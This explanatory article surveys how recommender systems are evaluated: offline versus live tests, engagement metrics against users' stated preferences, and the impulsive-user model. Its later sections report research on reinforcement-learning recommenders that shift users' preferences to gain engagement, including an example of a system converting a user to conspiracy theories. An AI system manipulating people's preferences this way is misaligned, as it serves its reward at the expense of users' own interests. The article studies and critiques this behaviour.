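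That is impressive, but it rests on only 11 tests. If the figure is an ordinary squared correlation, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 95%. A correlation can also be high when every estimate is twice the true effect. The Netflix researchers tried several estimators before choosing this one, and if they judged them on the same 11 tests, the figure overstates how well the method predicts. They also predicted the effect of removing something already in the log, which is easier than predicting how people will respond to a new recommender.

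*A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (2026) shows that a live A/B test can pick the worse of two algorithms more often than offline evaluation does. Offline evaluation scores both algorithms on the same logged users, so if the log happens to contain unusually keen users, both scores are too high and the difference between them hardly changes. An A/B test gives each algorithm different users, so chance differences between the two groups affect the comparison.

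If one algorithm is truly better by 1 point, a live test whose scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 point picks the wrong algorithm about 24% of the time. An offline evaluation whose errors have a standard deviation of 3 points picks the wrong one only about 15% of the time if the two algorithms' errors have a correlation of 0.95. Sharing data between the two scores cancels only chance errors. If the log lacks the situations that a new algorithm would create, that algorithm's score can still be wrong.

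Companies often use the log to decide what to test. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) looks for behaviour within a session that precedes a lasting return to the service. It defines a lasting return as a change from using the service on at most one day in each of two weeks to using it on at least three days in each of the next two. The result is a ranked list of candidate rewards for live tests. The list can't show that encouraging a behaviour would bring people back, because people who were already about to return may have behaved differently.

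Researchers outside these companies rarely have live users to experiment on, so many use simulated ones. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed recommenders built on language-model agents and found that the share of papers using agents as simulated users rose from 13.3% in 2024 to 24.7% in 2025. It lists calibrating these simulators against real people as an unresolved problem.

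### What companies measure and publish

Most of the published outcomes are sessions, clicks, minutes, saves and revenue, which services already record. *RecoMind* describes its gains in watching as gains in satisfaction. LinkedIn reports sessions, notifications and click rates, but not how many people turned notifications off or whether users were glad of the extra visits. These figures do not show whether engagement reflects what users want.

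Longer-term outcomes are harder to measure because return visits are rare and delayed, and no single recommendation causes them. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a two-month test at Pinterest with about 12 million users in each group. The tested recommender, which did not use reinforcement learning, raised clicks on revisited items by 0.95% to 1.42%. Two months is long for a published test, but many people use such a service for years.

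Few tests use leaving the service as their main outcome. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) describes a four-week test on the Japanese job-matching platform Wantedly Visit that compared a recommender designed to keep users with one designed to produce the most matches. According to the paper, it is probably among the first direct comparisons of this kind on a real two-sided platform. The test randomly assigned recruiters to the two recommenders, but its main outcome was whether job-seekers left. It also tracked whether companies left. Some job-seekers could encounter both recommenders, which would tend to make any real difference look smaller.

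Companies also have little reason to publish policies that failed. LinkedIn's 0.72% is the result for the best-performing of its Decision Transformer policies, and the best result from several one-week tests is usually partly due to luck. Testing that policy again would show how much, but the paper does not report a second test.

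## Comparing inferred preferences with what people say they want

A user model can correctly predict that someone will watch another clip but be wrong about whether they would endorse that choice the next morning. The usual way to find out is to ask people, but their answers can be misleading too. Behaviour alone cannot settle what someone prefers, as Armstrong and Mindermann argued, so comparing inferred with stated preferences involves a judgement about which evidence to trust.

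### An impulsive side and a reflective side

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a user as having an impulsive side and a reflective side. If a clip appeals to the impulsive side, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to continue. It also decides whether to open the app, knowing that the impulsive side may keep the user there too long.

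Three numbers describe the clips. The average value of a clip to the reflective side, while it is still interested, is *v*. The probability that it still wants more after each clip is *q*. The probability that a clip triggers the impulsive side is *p*, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness. If *W* is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time a clip takes, the averages for a session are

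benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

clips watched = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

In each formula, the first term covers the clips the reflective side wants and the second covers those the user watches after that interest runs out. If the benefit would be negative, the user stays away and both numbers are 0.

Suppose *W* is 1 and *v* is 1.5. The last column of the table gives the reward per clip that a researcher would infer with the earlier watch-or-leave model, using a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 0 for leaving and the average session length. Opening the app counts as choosing the first clip.

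| Clips on offer | *q* | *p* | Clips watched | Real benefit | Inferred reward per clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.50 | 0.00 |
| More lasting interest | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 3.00 | 0.04 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Very moreish | 0.80 | 0.70 | 7.3 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Slightly more moreish still | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | No sessions to fit |

As moreishness rises from 0 to 0.7, the inferred reward rises while the benefit nearly disappears. A recommender trained on that reward would choose the very moreish clips, which are the worst of the four kinds that people still watch. Sessions get longer until moreishness passes about 0.71, when the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only moreishness varies, the clips that produce the longest sessions give the user no benefit.

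Adding an impulsive side to the fitted model would not alone fix this, because swapping *p* and *q* can change the benefit without changing the distribution of session lengths, as long as the user still visits. With *v* = 4, for example, the benefit is 14 if *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.8, but 2 if *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.5.

Long sessions are not necessarily bad in this model. Maximising viewing comes close to maximising benefit if no clips are very moreish and all have similar value. Moreish clips may also be more enjoyable, in which case some moreishness helps. Even without impulses, the amount of viewing can be a misleading measure of benefit, for instance when a long series of instructional videos replaces a short one that would have been enough. The analysis is purely theoretical, and it makes the normative assumption that the reflective side's preferences are the user's real ones.

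### What Twitter users said they wanted to see

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2025) reports a February 2023 test of whether a ranking based on engagement gave people what they said they wanted. The researchers recruited 806 adults in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten posts Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and hid them while it did so. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from the accounts that person followed.

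Participants then saw the posts from both lists in random order. For each post, they said whether they wanted Twitter to show them others like it, what emotions its author expressed and how the post made them feel. If they considered a post political, they also answered questions about its slant and its hostility towards the other side. The table shows how the engagement-based list differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

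| Outcome | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Reader wants to see posts like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Anger the author expresses | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader feels | +0.27 | +0.37 |

People slightly preferred the posts chosen by the engagement-based ranking overall (*p* = 0.022), but they liked its political posts less than the political posts in the chronological ranking (*p* = 0.005). The engagement-based posts were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. They made readers happier as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious. In Twitter's internal experiments, people had spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based ranking, so time spent would have been a poor guide to which political posts people wanted.

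The audit compared each person's answers with the output of a system that learned from everyone's engagement, not with that person's own clicks, so it can't show how well a reward fitted to one person would have done. The chronological list isn't a neutral baseline, because Twitter's recommendations had influenced whom people followed. Participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and the study covers one moment in the platform's history.

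Milli and colleagues also built a third list for each person, containing the ten posts they most wanted to see out of about twenty. These posts were less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement-based ones. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing posts by the other side, and nearly all of the drop in hostility from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both lists. Following stated preferences may therefore give people more of what they already believe, although a platform with millions of posts might find civil ones from opponents that people would welcome.

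### Where behaviour and stated preferences agree

Some kinds of behaviour match stated preferences much better than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024. Participants reported their personal values, such as caring, tradition and achievement, and a language model labelled the values expressed in posts. The researchers calculated how closely each participant's ranking of values matched the ranking in different sets of posts, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order).

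People's stated values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. The correlation with the values that X's ranking made more prominent was −0.15. Likes and reposts correlated with stated values in both parties, at between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies showed almost no correlation (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), perhaps because people often reply to argue. Epstein and colleagues suggest that arguing with a post brings more posts of the same kind, because X can give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

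Their study did not test that explanation causally, and it provides little evidence on replies. It recorded 961 labelled likes, reposts and replies by 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be only about 65 replies. The size of the difference between parties is also uncertain, because a replication found a slightly positive match between X's ranking and Republicans' values.

News readers' clicks partly match the interests they state. For 77% of the 698 users in *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), the category they clicked most was one of their stated interests. Randomly reassigned interests would have matched 55% to 62% of the time. The full sets overlapped much less. On average, 23% of the categories a user had stated or clicked appeared in both sets, compared with 14% to 16% by chance. Stated interests therefore include many people's main subject but miss much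 of what else they read. Clicks also depend on which stories the recommender displayed.

### The defence of behavioural data

Services can log behaviour on every visit, but people seldom answer questions. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) report in *You Know What You Will Like* that users of the film site MovieLens left 98.8% of 3.0 million prompts about films unanswered. Questions also interrupt people, so services ask few of them. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a short-video app that attaches a satisfaction question to about 0.5% of views. At MovieLens's answer rate, a million views would produce about 60 answers, though people would probably be more likely to answer a quick question about a video they had just watched.

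People who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026) notes that modelling who responds can improve estimates of satisfaction. Answers also depend on how a question is worded. At a workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms, several said that asking whether someone likes a post gets quite different answers from asking whether it is good for the world (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024, *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*). On five-point scales, people rarely choose anything below 4. One way to avoid this is to make people choose between options. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), participants divide a fixed number of coins among kinds of post.

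Engagement-based ranking also seems to give people something they come back for. When Facebook and Instagram switched some users to largely chronological feeds in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months. Ranking by other signals may retain people better still. Workshop participants reported that saving a post, following its author or writing a long comment tends to predict continued use of a service better than a quick reaction does. In 2012, YouTube replaced clicks as its target with a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but more people kept using the service in the long run.

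Long-term effects can reverse short-term ones, so a short test can lead to the wrong conclusion. When YouTube ranked sensational videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group.

Most of this evidence concerns whether people return, which doesn't establish that they endorse their use. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, returning is good evidence of endorsement because the reflective side decides whether to open the app. The evidence is weaker if people open it out of habit. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who act partly from habit and partly from planning. With a recommender built only for engagement, users for whom most content was addictive mostly settled into addiction-like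 use, while users for whom most content was not addictive gradually left. This shows how the users who return most could be among the worst served, although the simulation contains no data from real people.

Signs of rejection are more directly linked to considered judgement. Cunningham and colleagues report that hiding or downvoting a post often agrees closely with survey answers about it. These signals are rare; in one Facebook analysis, they were about 0.5% as common as positive reactions. Even so, adding predicted dislikes to Facebook's ranking raised the score for whether posts were worth people's time by 3.3% and cut the prevalence of viral inflammatory posts by 8% to 10%.

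### Combining logs with answers

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual posts. Any given user answers surveys about only a few posts, so platforms train a model on the answers they have and use it to predict the rest from behaviour and content. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which would account for only 4% of the variation.

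Even weak predictions can help when a platform applies them to many posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added to its ranking predictions of whether people would say political posts were worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models was associated with better long-term user retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

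MovieLens data give a more exact measure of what asking people adds. From 2023 to 2024, the site asked members how they expected to rate films they had not seen. In 551 cases, the member rated the film at least a day later. Chen and colleagues compared these forecasts with predictions from the site's own recommender and from models they trained on up to 33 million earlier ratings.

| Forecast | Correlation with the later rating | Pairs of films in the right order |
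|---|---|---|
| Member's own | 0.69 | 72% |
| MovieLens recommender | 0.34 | 56% |
| Trained recommenders | 0.54 to 0.59 | 64% to 67% |

Members ordered pairs of films more accurately than the trained recommenders did, but the difference could be due to chance. For old films with many ratings, the machines did as well as members or better. But adding the member's forecast for a film to all the machine predictions reduced the average squared error by 26%, and averages of the member's earlier forecasts for other films could not replace that forecast. So members knew something about their reaction to a particular film that the ratings data did not contain.

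Only about 2% of the 26,020 forecasts led to a rating that the study could use, and people mostly watch films they expect to like. The ratings are also self-reported, and members might give ratings that match their earlier forecasts. To check for this, Chen and colleagues looked at films that members had rated years before but later reported as unseen. Forecasts for these films still correlated at 0.67 with the old ratings, which the forecasts could not have influenced.

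A team with too few survey answers to train a recommender can still use them to check how it interprets its log. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length at first and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish (hard to stop consuming). The team could also ask how long people had meant to stay, or insert a pause and see who leaves. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a pause has little effect on someone who is still interested but gives someone who is staying only on impulse a chance to stop.

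### When the recommender changes what people want

A recommender can also increase engagement by changing its users' preferences, for example towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose estimating such changes from logged behaviour before releasing a new recommender. They represent a user's preferences at each moment as a list of numbers that determines how much the user values each item, and assume that the user chooses among the displayed items according to a version of the softmax rule.

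1. Train a neural network to predict a user's current preferences from past displays and choices. The log contains no preferences, so training adjusts the network until the preferences it predicts make the recorded next choices probable.
2. Let the new recommender pick a display, and simulate the user's choice from the predicted preferences.
3. Add that display and choice to the user's history, and predict the preferences again.
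4. Repeat for many steps and many users.

To judge the resulting changes, the method also values the chosen items under the user's initial preferences and under the "natural" preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations. A penalised recommender's reward is the sum of the values under current, initial and natural preferences, which reduces its incentive to change users in ways that lead to low values under the initial or natural preferences.

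Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose preferences drift towards those they expect the recommender to satisfy. The table shows the total value of the items users chose when the recommenders were trained directly on these simulated users.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
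| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, reinforcement learning pushed users' preferences into a small region where their choices were more predictable. The items these users chose had no value by their initial preferences. The penalty largely prevented this, but it also reduced the items' value under users' current preferences by 30%, a larger drop than the "slightly lower engagement" the paper describes. The penalised recommender was trained on all three measures, so its high scores show that the penalty works as designed but don't show that users are better off.

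Real developers would have to train on a model learned from the log. Carroll and colleagues did this with 10,000 simulated histories of ten choices each, and the penalised recommender did almost as well as before. However, the learned model overestimated the unpenalised recommender's total across the three measures, giving 7.17 when the true total was 3.36. It still ranked the two recommenders correctly.

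The researchers deliberately built a setting in which a recommender does better by changing users' preferences, and they note that nobody has measured how much unwanted influence recommenders have in practice. Random recommendations are also a questionable standard for how preferences would develop naturally, since few people choose what to watch at random.

Even perfect estimates would leave open which preferences should count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he came to believe them. Showing him the first one has a reward of −100 by his present preferences, and each later one has a reward of +100 by his new preferences. A system that judges each step by Bob's preferences at the time will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead.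 Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks optimise roughly this objective.

Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences protects him only if he starts as a sceptic. If he already believes the theories, the system will keep showing them to him indefinitely, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either allows influence that seems wrong or is so cautious that it would often have the system do nothing. The numbers alone can't determine the right objective, because the same numbers could describe a music app that gradually teaches someone to love opera, which most people would welcome.

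Asking people doesn't always resolve this. In another of their examples, Alice tells an assistant to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order her a burger. She states clearly what she wants both times, and a survey would record whichever preference she held on the day she answered.
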